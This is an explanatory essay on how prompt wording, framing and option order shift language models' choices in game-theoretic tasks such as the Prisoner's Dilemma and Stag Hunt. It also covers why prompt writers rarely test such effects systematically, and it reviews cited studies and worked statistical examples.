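# How prompt wording changes the strategic choices of language models, and why people rarely test it systematically

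## What it means for a model's choice to depend on wording

A large language model is a program that answers text with text. People direct it by writing a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, a description of the situation, a record of what has happened so far, and the form the answer should take. Increasingly, the answer is a decision whose value depends on what someone else decides, such as an offer in a negotiation or a price in a market. Game theorists call any such situation a game. A model may choose differently in the same game when the prompt describes it in different words. The usual name for this is prompt sensitivity.

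In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for the same game. The first describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ten rounds and two actions in each, "Cooperate" and "Defect". The second describes ten rounds with "another participant" and offers a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. Both prompts use the same payoffs and set the goal of maximizing total points. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, the second wording raised cooperation by 19 percentage points. For three models from other companies, cooperation changed by nine points or less.

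The first prompt is a plain points game, but it isn't perfectly neutral because it names a famous game and "cooperate" is already a word of praise. A more neutral version would call the actions A and B.

### The game underneath

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Model defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players each pick an action without seeing the other's pick, and the two picks together determine the payoffs, which are the points each player gets (the table lists the model's first). If the other player cooperates, the model gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, the model gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns the model more points either way, which makes it the dominant action. The other player faces the same payoffs, so two players who each look after their own points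 both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The exact payoffs can vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises whenever a player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone.

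So much for one-shot play, where the players meet once. When they meet repeatedly, a player can answer a defection today with a defection tomorrow, and cooperation may pay. Whether it does depends on what the players know about the end. If both know that there are exactly ten rounds, the tenth is a one-shot game and both should defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth can then alter the tenth, so they should defect in the ninth too, and the argument runs back to the first round. (People seldom play long games this way until the last few rounds, and a player who doubts that the other will follow the argument may do well to cooperate for a while.)

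If there is always some chance *p* of another round, the argument has no last round to start from. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an average of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/2, and cooperation earns more above that. A prompt that states the number of rounds therefore describes a different game from one that leaves it out, even if the two prompts look alike.

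### What goes into the prompt

A prompt for a strategic task usually has six parts:

- the rules: who the players are, what each may do, what each can see, how many rounds there are;
- the payoffs for each combination of actions;
- the goal, here to maximize total points;
- a persona, which is the character or strategy the model should adopt (Ye and colleagues used a "strategic participant" who studies the opponent "for exploitable patterns", and kept it in both of the prompts above);
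- the history of earlier rounds, as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics;
- the answer format, so that a parser, the program that turns a written answer into a recorded move, can find the choice.

The rules and payoffs make up the game, and the goal and persona set what the model should try to achieve in it. History and answer format can also affect the result. The parser in this experiment recorded a defection whenever it found no valid action after one retry, so a wording that produced garbled answers would have lowered the measured cooperation rate even if the model's strategy stayed the same.

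### From single answers to a rate

A model given the same prompt twice may choose two different moves. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that at each step the software turns the model's output into a probability distribution over tokens, the short pieces of text that make up an answer, and draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most likely one, which should remove chance, yet answers from commercial services still vary. Some models no longer accept the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as ignoring it.

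A model's choice in a game is a distribution over actions rather than a single answer. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) estimates this distribution by repeating the query many times and calculating the share of answers that choose each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two actions, the cooperation rate is enough to describe the distribution.

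Prompt sensitivity can now have an exact meaning. Let *Y* be the outcome of interest. Ye and colleagues take the difference in its expected value between two prompts,

Δ = E[*Y* | prompt B] − E[*Y* | prompt A],

and call the absolute size of Δ the sensitivity. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model cooperates in 40 percent of runs under the points prompt and in 65 percent under the "exploit" prompt. Then Δ is +25 percentage points.

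The outcome *Y* can also be points earned instead of cooperation, and the effect of wording then depends on the opponent. A figure for sensitivity therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcome and opponent it refers to. In a one-shot game against a player who always cooperates, a model with cooperation rate *q* earns 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) points on average, so the second prompt lowers its result from 4.2 to 3.7. Against a copy of itself that has the same prompt and chooses independently, it earns 1 + 3*q* − *q*² on average, so the second prompt raises its result from 2.04 to 2.53.

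Low sensitivity does not prove skill either. A model that always cooperates, regardless of the prompt, has a sensitivity of zero, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn that a model can be perfectly stable because it ignores the game.

### Chance, obedience and sensitivity

A model may choose a different move under a different prompt purely by chance. If a model cooperates 40 percent of the time on a given prompt, two runs of that same prompt will produce different moves 48 percent of the time. Someone who changed a word between the runs might wrongly attribute the difference to that word.

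A change in a model's choice may also show that it is following instructions. If the prompt replaces "maximize your total points" with an instruction to maximize both players' points together, the sums to compare become 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is now the dominant action, since it gives 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. A model that switches from defecting to cooperating has done what the writer asked. The same applies to personas with different content. A model told to be a generous partner should not play like one told to look for weaknesses. A large difference between such prompts is desirable because it means the instructions take effect.

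Prompt sensitivity is clearly a fault only when a model's behaviour changes under a payoff-preserving rewording, one that leaves the players, actions, information and payoffs unchanged. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give a precise test for the payoffs. Each action in one version is paired with exactly one action in the other, and every combination of actions must then give each player the same payoff in both versions. In the opening case, "Cooperate" is paired with cooperating fairly and "Defect" with exploiting, and the payoffs match in all four cells. The test covers only the payoff table, so the writer still has to make sure that the goal and the information are unchanged.

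Models fail this standard in basic ways. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the scale of the payoffs, which standard game theory treats as irrelevant, affects how much models cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the labels Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square changed the larger models' behavior from near-total cooperation to mixed play.

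### Does "exploit" only rename an action?

The argument that such shifts are a fault relies on decision theory's principle of description invariance, which holds that a choice should not change when the same options are described in equivalent terms. On this view, "exploit" is a label for the action that earns 5 points or 1, and a model whose goal is to maximize points has no reason to treat it differently from "defect".

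In *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) argue that people's choices depend on more than the payoff table. A table of money or points doesn't show how much the players value each outcome, and people also care about doing what they see as right. The paper reviews experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one person offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the second refuses. Responders refused more often when the option read "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it read "reducing the proposer's payoff". *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) concludes that a utility function must depend on the language that describes the actions. If that is right, the prompt about exploiting a person and the prompt about defecting in a points game pose different problems.

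The evidence from people is mixed. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) labelled the choices "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some participants and "A" and "B" for others, with the same payoffs. The moral labels made participants more willing to spend money to punish a partner who defected, but they raised cooperation only in the experiment where partners also punished participants.

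*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) points out that speakers do not choose between equivalent descriptions at random. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about the cup's past that the phrase doesn't logically imply. By the same reasoning, a prompt writer who types "exploit the other person" has probably revealed some disapproval, and a model that becomes more cooperative may be responding to evidence about what the writer wants. McKenzie and colleagues add that preferences are often incomplete. If a person's values don't settle how to weigh money against fairness, neither option is best, and choosing differently under two descriptions doesn't prove that the person made an error.

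These arguments only partly excuse the model. Both of the opening prompts state an explicit goal measured in points, and a writer who wanted fairness to count could have asked for it. In one-shot play, the word is also no use as a clue to what the other player will do, because defecting scores more points whatever the other player does. (Over ten rounds it could be useful, since expecting a cooperative partner can make early cooperation worthwhile.) And the arguments barely apply to rewordings with no moral content. Ye and colleagues also presented one persona, nearly word for word, first as prose and then as a bulleted list. This change in layout has nothing to do with fairness, yet it shifted cooperation between paired copies in all four models.

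Daniel Kahneman, whom McKenzie and colleagues quote, wanted the decision maker to look at both versions and judge whether the difference between them justifies different choices. For a prompted model, the natural judge is the principal, the person or firm it acts for. A principal who meant "exploit" as a moral warning got what they asked for, but one who typed it because it was the first verb that came to mind got an effect they didn't intend, even if the model's response to the word was reasonable.

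### Why unmeasured sensitivity does the most harm

The principal can only make that judgement after seeing that the wording mattered, and whether they see this depends on how they write prompts. Opportunistic prompting means changing a prompt in reaction to the last output, without a fixed set of tests. Systematic prompting means comparing prompts on a fixed set of cases, with repeated runs and a criterion chosen beforehand.

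With the invented cooperation rates of 40 and 65 percent, somebody who runs each prompt once will see the same move from both in 47 percent of comparisons and conclude that the wording makes no difference. In another 14 percent, they will see cooperation under the first prompt and defection under the second, the reverse of the real tendency. The comparison shows the right direction in the remaining 39 percent, but they can't tell that result from luck. If they dislike what they saw, they will change the prompt, and they won't know the effect of the new wording either.

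Most people who write prompts rarely test how the wording affects the model's choices. An effect of 25 points can then shift an agent's offers or prices for as long as the agent runs, while the principal attributes the results to the model's character or the other side's toughness. Somebody who has measured the effect can choose the wording that produces the behaviour they want, or at least stop treating the result from one prompt as a fact about the model.

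## How people without training write and test prompts, and why

Much of what researchers know about how untrained people write prompts goes back to *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a study in which ten people were asked to design a chatbot that talks a user through a recipe. None of the ten was an expert in AI. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers and three had little or no programming experience, according to *Community Perspective*, Schmidt Sciences' interview with the co-author Qian Yang.

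The participants used BotDesigner, a tool the researchers had built around OpenAI's GPT-3. Users shape a bot only by writing instructions and examples in ordinary language. They can also test a prompt on a range of possible conversations to see how the bot handles input they hadn't planned for.

None of the ten used the tool for systematic testing. They talked to the bot until they got a reply they disliked, changed the prompt to fix that reply, and talked to it again. If the next reply looked right, they tended to treat the problem as solved. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this opportunistic exploration and found that people who worked this way struggled to make steady progress. Even the professional programmers, who presumably test code at work, didn't test their prompts systematically.

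The study covered only one task, with a model far weaker than current ones. No participant worked systematically, so the study can't show how much unsystematic testing hurt their results.

### What educators did after a course

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied a much larger record. They followed 87 people in higher education who took an online course on using AI. The course taught participants how to write prompts and evaluate a model's answers before they built anything. The participants then made 214 chatbots on Playlab, a platform that stores every conversation with every bot, and the researchers sorted the bots by how their builders had tested them.

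| How the builder tested | Share of bots | Share of educators, by the most thorough testing they did on any bot |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, revised and tested again | 14% | 23% |
| Ran a few deliberate tests | 29% | 38% |
| Explored casually | 39% | 23% |
| Did little or no testing | 19% | 16% |

The median educator held three test conversations, and five enthusiasts accounted for half of the total. Of the bots that were tested at all, 61 percent were tested on only one day. Thirteen percent of the prompts still had unfilled blanks from the course's template.

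The exact percentages are uncertain because Playlab keeps no history of changes to a prompt. The researchers had to infer revisions from the conversations, and a language model did most of the sorting, though it agreed closely with a human on a sample. Even if the true share of builders who tested and revised their prompts were twice as high, they would still be a minority, despite the builders having just taken a course on the subject.

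### Revising without an answer key

People who revise prompts opportunistically, fixing whatever they dislike, might still end up with a good prompt, only more slowly. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested this idea on a labelling task, where the model's accuracy can be measured.

Their 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, used language models regularly, but only five had ever used one to label data. Each wrote a prompt telling GPT-4o to rate tweets about COVID on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, aiming to get the ratings they would give themselves. After each round, the participant looked at the model's ratings and revised the prompt, at least four times in all. The "dark" in the title refers to the lack of correct answers to check against. Each participant rated 50 new tweets by hand only at the end, and the researchers then measured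 how well every version of that person's prompt reproduced those ratings.

After four revisions, nine participants had a more accurate prompt, ten had a less accurate one, and one had a prompt that was as accurate as before. Average accuracy rose from 54.2 to 55.3 percent. The average squared distance between the model's rating and the participant's, which also reflects how far off wrong answers are, increased slightly. Participants still gave the tool 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

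With 50 test tweets, a single tweet changes the accuracy by two percentage points, so some of these changes must be due to chance. The safer reading is that revision had no consistent effect in either direction, rather than that ten people made their prompts worse.

 

Seeing more output seems to have helped. Six of the ten participants who saw 50 tweets per round improved, compared with three of the ten who saw only 10. The difference is only suggestive because the groups were so small.

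The researchers also tried DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically by scoring variants against examples with known answers. They gave it the participants' prompts and the examples each participant had approved, about eleven per person by the end. None of its four methods improved accuracy consistently. At the end of the session, the prompts they produced scored between 52.8 and 53.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for the participants' own prompts. He, Naphade and Huang suspect that eleven examples were too few, and they recommend labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before starting.

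### Expectations carried over from people

People work like this partly because a prompt looks like an instruction to a person. Yang recalls in the Schmidt Sciences interview that participants were reluctant to repeat an instruction, even after hearing that repetition helped, because it felt impolite. Expecting a model to behave like a person also makes testing seem unnecessary. People don't give a colleague the same instruction thirty times to find out how often they follow it, because a colleague who understood it today will probably understand it tomorrow.

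*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured how people expect an AI chatbot to choose in economic decisions, including two games. The 300 participants made their own choices, then predicted the average choice of a chatbot acting for a human user. They earned money for accurate predictions and could read the exact instructions the chatbot had received. One game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the actions. In the other, players guess a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

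In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model, GPT-4o, chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. The paper describes both errors with one formula. Let *a* be a person's own choice, *m* the average person's choice, and *b* the gap between the model's actual choice and *m*. The person then expects the model to choose

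ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m* + *rb*.

Here ρ is how far people project their own preferences onto the model, and *r* is how much of the actual difference between the model and people they anticipate. Someone with correct beliefs has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. In an invented example, people give away 25 of 100 tokens on average and the model gives 45, so *b* is 20. A person who would give 5, with ρ = 0.4 and *r* = 0.3, expects the model to give 2 + 15 + 6 = 23 tokens, just over half of what it actually gives.

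People who believe they already know what a language model will do have little reason to test it. In the paper's theoretical model, they also delegate too many decisions. A better language model can leave them worse off if the improvement leads them to delegate decisions they should have kept.

Experience with AI didn't make the predictions noticeably more accurate. Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect, but He, Shorrer and Xia think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto them. When people with different preferences do this, their predictions about the same model and prompt can't all be right.

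### Judging a model from one output

People also generalize from very little evidence, both from one run of a prompt to all its runs and from the situation they tried to others.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its ability to answer another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected almost 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They generalised when two questions looked related to them, but a model's abilities may not follow the same pattern.

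The paper gives the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve the hardest problems will trust it with single-variable calculus too. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic may serve the same user better, because they won't ask it for calculus at all. In the paper's tests, when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found in an experiment that people expect an AI's abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't, which is one reason such errors persist.

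These experiments used questions with correct answers. Someone testing a negotiation agent would overgeneralize in a similar way if they saw it hold firm against a low offer and concluded that it would also hold firm against a threat or a sad story.

### Not knowing what to ask for

A systematic test needs a statement of what should happen, and people often don't have one when they start writing. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) names this problem. Older theories of interface design describe two gaps between a person and a machine: working out how to make it do something, and understanding what it did. The designer of a calculator or word processor has already decided what it can do, but a language model accepts any request, so its user must first imagine both the task and a good result.

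According to the paper, people may not know how to break their goal into something the model can do, how to phrase the request, or what a good output would look like. For example, "write a toast for Taylor" leaves out who Taylor is, the occasion and the length. People would settle these questions while writing the toast themselves, but when they delegate it, they skip that work and then have no clear standard for judging the result.

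Similarly, a principal who tells an agent to "get a good price but stay friendly" may never have decided how much money friendliness is worth, and may accept whatever trade-off they see in the first transcript they read. Subramonyam and colleagues warn of this kind of fixation, in which people anchor on the first output and make small repairs to it instead of looking for a different approach.

Their paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment on prompting, but later observations fit it. In He, Naphade and Huang's labelling study, eight participants could read the model's explanations for its ratings and twelve could not. Only two of the eight improved their prompts, compared with seven of the twelve, and the eight also ended up agreeing more with one another. The researchers suspect that the explanations drew participants toward the model's way of rating, although the task was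 to teach the model their own. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people generating 3D scenes, one participant asked whether to write the prompt like a story and whether broken English would work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge.

Some people now have another model write their prompts. *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026) describes casual users of 3D modelling tools who had ChatGPT draft and refine theirs. This can help with phrasing, but users still have to decide what they want.

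### No agreed measure, and a high price for checking

Even people who know what they want from a prompt may be unable to score its output. Participants in the labelling study rated the same kind of tweets on the same scale, but their agreement with one another averaged only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore could not have used an outside answer key to check whether their prompts were improving. The professional developers in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) also had no way to quantify correctness for their custom tasks, so they relied heavily on reading outputs.

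People can still struggle to write good prompts when they have a way to measure the results. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 120 beginning programmers wrote and edited prompts for code, and a program automatically checked whether the code was correct. The beginners struggled even with problems at their own level.

Systematic testing also takes time. Running a prompt thirty times is usually cheap, but somebody has to read thirty conversations. One participant in the labelling study described even their usual, unsystematic trial and error as "really time-consuming". According to Subramonyam and colleagues, people put more work into a prompt only if they expect a noticeably better output. Somebody who has just seen a good output expects little from further checking. Participants who reviewed 10 tweets per round reported somewhat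 more satisfaction than those who reviewed 50, although fewer of them improved (the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant).

### Habits from end-user programming

People who build a spreadsheet for their own budget are programming, but they don't think of themselves as programmers. They want the total, and once it looks right they move on. Researchers call this end-user programming, and Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw its familiar problems in their participants. Moving on is even easier with a prompt, because it contains no formulas and a bad instruction produces a fluent answer instead of an error message.

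This explanation overlaps with the others, and none of the studies separates their effects. Knowing how to test doesn't seem to be enough to make people test systematically, judging by the professional programmers in the cooking chatbot study. Having a score doesn't seem to be enough either, judging by the beginners in Babe and colleagues' study. Fixing only one of the causes therefore probably won't work.

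### How little a few good outputs prove

Suppose that a prompt fails in a share *f* of all runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *f*:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

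| Successes with no failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One good output is very weak evidence that a prompt is reliable. The median educator held three test conversations. Even if all three went well, the bot could still fail more often than it works, because the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 63 percent. The true rate is probably much lower, but the three tests alone don't show that.

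Someone who abandons a prompt after one bad output may be abandoning a very good one, because even a prompt that fails only 5 percent of the time can fail on its first run.

Opportunistic prompting weakens the evidence further, because every edit creates a new, untested prompt. Three conversations with three versions amount to one trial of each. People also stop when they see the result they want. Suppose a prompt works half the time and edits make no difference. People who edit after each failure and stop at the first success will need two tries on average. Half of them will fail at first, make at least one edit, and see a success immediately after the last one. As far as those people can tell, they will have good reason to think that the edit worked.

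### When trial and error is good enough

A prompt's failure rate matters little to someone who wants a single answer and can check it. If a model writes a bad toast, the user reads it, asks again and loses a minute.

Trial and error is also a sensible way to learn what a system can do. Participants in *From Prompts to Worlds* often began with simple prompts to see how the system would respond before committing to details. A systematic test at that stage would have measured a prompt they didn't intend to keep. Practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) use quick "vibe checks" to learn what to look for in a formal evaluation.

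Experts also work opportunistically. One engineer in *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023) called prompt writing "more of an art than a science". A developer in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* tries a prompt by hand on three or four examples, and moves to 50 or 100 only with a proper evaluation setup. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), practitioners make a small change and look at a handful of outputs to get a sense of its effect. Researchers work this way too. For *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025), the first author went through five prompts until content with the output. So many competent people may do this because it works well enough, or because its drawbacks are hard for them to see.

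The best evidence that unsystematic testing works well enough comes from the educators who built chatbots. Among the 36 bots that students and other users later talked to, those with more test conversations didn't fail less often (the correlation was 0.05), and failure rates didn't differ detectably between the kinds of testing. But with so few bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also counted any departure from a bot's own prompt as a failure, so if careful builders wrote more demanding prompts, their bots had more ways to fail.

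Another explanation from Xiao and colleagues is that the educators tested the wrong things. The educators' test conversations covered 91 percent of the routine uses that people later brought to the bots, but only 26 percent of the adversarial ones, such as trying to get a bot to do the user's homework.

### Why a strategic task is harder to test

The bot stands in for a teacher who wants students to work for the answer, but some students just want to be told. This conflict is the closest these studies come to a game, and it is where the testing failed. Users tried to extract answers from eight of the bots, but the builders had tested for that on only two, perhaps because a teacher testing a tutor naturally plays the student they hope to have. In 92 percent of the cases where a bot simply handed over the answer, its prompt already told it not to.

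In a strategic task, every result depends on another player in this way. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, a model might always cooperate under one prompt. Under another, it might cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game. A tester who always cooperates will see ten rounds of cooperation and 30 points for each side under both prompts. Against an opponent who always defects, the model earns 0 points to the opponent's 50 under the first prompt, and 9 to the opponent's 14 under the second.

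More runs don't solve this problem. After thirty games without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 10 percent, but only against players similar to the one in the test. A real opponent may play very differently, and has a reason to look for weaknesses the tester missed.

The score is also harder to interpret. An agent that defects in a one-shot game gets 5 points or 1, depending only on what the other player did, so someone who sees the 1 may change a prompt that had nothing wrong with it. In a longer game, a small change in the agent's opening move can change the other player's reply, and after a few rounds the two conversations have little in common. The tester can't tell from one pair of transcripts how much of the difference came from the wording.

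The prompt-writing studies here all concern chatbots, labels, code or 3D scenes, not agents that bargain or set prices, so applying their findings to strategic tasks is an inference. The prediction experiment by He, Shorrer and Xia supports part of that inference, since people misjudged the model in two games, but those people weren't writing prompts. Some of the causes may be weaker in games, where a program can count points or profits without anyone reading the transcripts. Firms with money at stake may also test more than teachers do. However, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that software projects that build agents mostly run conventional software tests and are much less systematic about testing what an agent does over several steps.

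## Which changes of wording alter a model's choices in games

Nobody can test every word of a prompt, so prompt writers have to guess which words matter, and experiments on games can inform that guess. Researchers have varied the story around a game, the order and names of the options, whether the payoffs appear as numbers, and whether the prompt contains a hint about how to play. Some of these changes took a model from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. Others had no visible effect, and often the same change affected one model but not another.

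### The story around the game

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave three models the same four games, each set in five stories. The players were two heads of state at a summit, two chief executives in a meeting, two industry leaders making a joint environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, or two friends trying to reach a compromise. In every game a player either cooperates or defects, and the games differ only in the ranking of the payoffs.

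| Game | A player's outcomes, best first | Best choice for someone who wants points |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect alone, both cooperate, both defect, cooperate alone | Defect |
| Snowdrift, also called Chicken | defect alone, both cooperate, cooperate alone, both defect | The opposite of the other player's choice |
| Stag Hunt | both cooperate, defect alone, both defect, cooperate alone | The same as the other player's choice |
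| Prisoner's Delight | both cooperate, defect alone, cooperate alone, both defect | Cooperate |

The researchers ran every combination of story and game 300 times with each model, which gave 6,000 choices per model. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and the story influenced its choices more than the game did. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game. In four of the stories, the model mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games. In the story about friends, it cooperated in nearly every run of every game. Both the story and the game affected Llama 2's choices.

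The article didn't include the individual choices, so Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off its charts and compared the business meeting with the chat between friends. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model cooperated in each story, with the business meeting first.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
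| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag Hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report as their main result that the friends story raised cooperation by 0.307, or about 31 percentage points. The differences in the table average 44 points. They multiplied that average by 0.7 to be cautious, and they say the 30 percent reduction is an assumption, not an estimate of how far they misread the charts. Their narrow 95 percent interval, 0.297 to 0.316, covers only chance variation between runs, not errors in reading the charts or the arbitrary choice of 0.7.

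The story's effect also differed between games, which the average doesn't show. For GPT-4, the story made no difference in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating earns more anyway, but it almost entirely determined whether the model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

It is debatable whether this rewording preserves the payoffs. Friends who are trying to reach a compromise have a goal that two chief executives in a meeting may not share, so a model that cooperates could be following an instruction. GPT-4's explanations in this story also stressed the long-term relationship over the immediate payoff, although the prompt described a game with no future rounds. Cooperation can make sense if the model treats the game as repeated. Either way, a principal who adds a friendly backstory just to make the prompt more vivid will get the cooperation too.

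A different retelling had almost no effect on one model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decides how many of that round's 20 tokens to put into a shared project. The program multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven copies are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its owner, so each copy does better by keeping it. But if everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

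Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then described the game as a "community project initiative" in which community members make investments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5 percent of its tokens under the original prompt and 94.0 percent under the new one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, changed more, giving five tokens or fewer in 69.3 percent of its decisions under the original prompt and 45.7 percent under the new one. The researchers concluded that the phrasing did not change the models' basic behavior, since o1-mini still contributed far less than Llama.

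Neither result is solid, because the researchers ran the retelling only once per model. The seven copies react to one another for 15 rounds, so the 105 contributions in a run are not 105 independent observations. Llama's stability is the more believable finding, because it contributed between 86 and 95 percent in six other single runs with different payoffs, endowments or punishments. o1-mini's drop in free-riding may also be real, since the rate stayed above 50 percent in all six of those runs. If so, the story may not be the only cause, because the new prompt also asked each player to consider what would be good for the community, and the original prompt had deliberately left out any such suggestion.

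### The order and names of the options

The order in which a prompt lists two options can affect a model's choice as much as the story around the game, even though the order, unlike the story, has no meaning to interpret.

Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested the effect of wording in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. They called the actions A and B and never named the game. They varied which label came first, which label stood for cooperation, and whether each player cared about their own points or the joint total. This made 16 versions of each game. They ran each version 100 times asking for the answer alone and 100 times asking the model to reason first.

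Every order appeared with the same mix of payoffs and goals. A model that ignored the order would therefore choose A equally often whether A came first or second. The table shows how often each model chose A in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Answer only: A listed first | Answer only: A listed second | Reasoning first: A listed first | Reasoning first: A listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 0% | 57% | 51% |
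| GPT-4-Turbo | 25% | 15% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 75% | 25% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 50% | 49% | 52% |

Telling a model to think step by step does not reliably remove its preference for an option based on the option's position. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B favored the first option when they answered immediately, and reasoning removed most of the effect. GPT-4o favored the second option, and reasoning barely reduced that preference. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gap grew from 10 points to 22 when it reasoned first.

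Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. In two Stag Hunt answers, the model chose B and called it the safer choice. In the first prompt, B was hunting the hare, which guarantees at least 2 points, but in the second it was hunting the stag, which can earn 0. A reader who saw only one of these answers would probably believe the explanation.

Herr and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tended to pick whichever action could lead to the largest joint payoff, even when the players' stated goals made the other action better. In the Stag Hunt, GPT-4o chose the cooperative action in about 80 percent of runs when it reasoned first, although this was the right choice in only half of the versions. Herr and colleagues think the models are biased toward the largest number in the prompt. In a single test, this bias would look the same as cooperation, and earlier researchers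 had taken such results as evidence that language models are cooperative.

Accuracy fell when a model's biases favored the wrong action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the drop ranged from 16 percent for GPT-4-Turbo to 34 percent for GPT-4o. Someone who tests a model with only one order could easily mistake a lucky match between that order and the right answer for strategic skill.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models. It contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, built from a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In 180 of them, the players can't communicate, and both do well if they pick the same option and badly if they don't. Choosing at random would succeed half the time. With the payoffs stated, two copies of the same model succeeded 85 percent of the time, but when the researchers shuffled the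 order of the options, success fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

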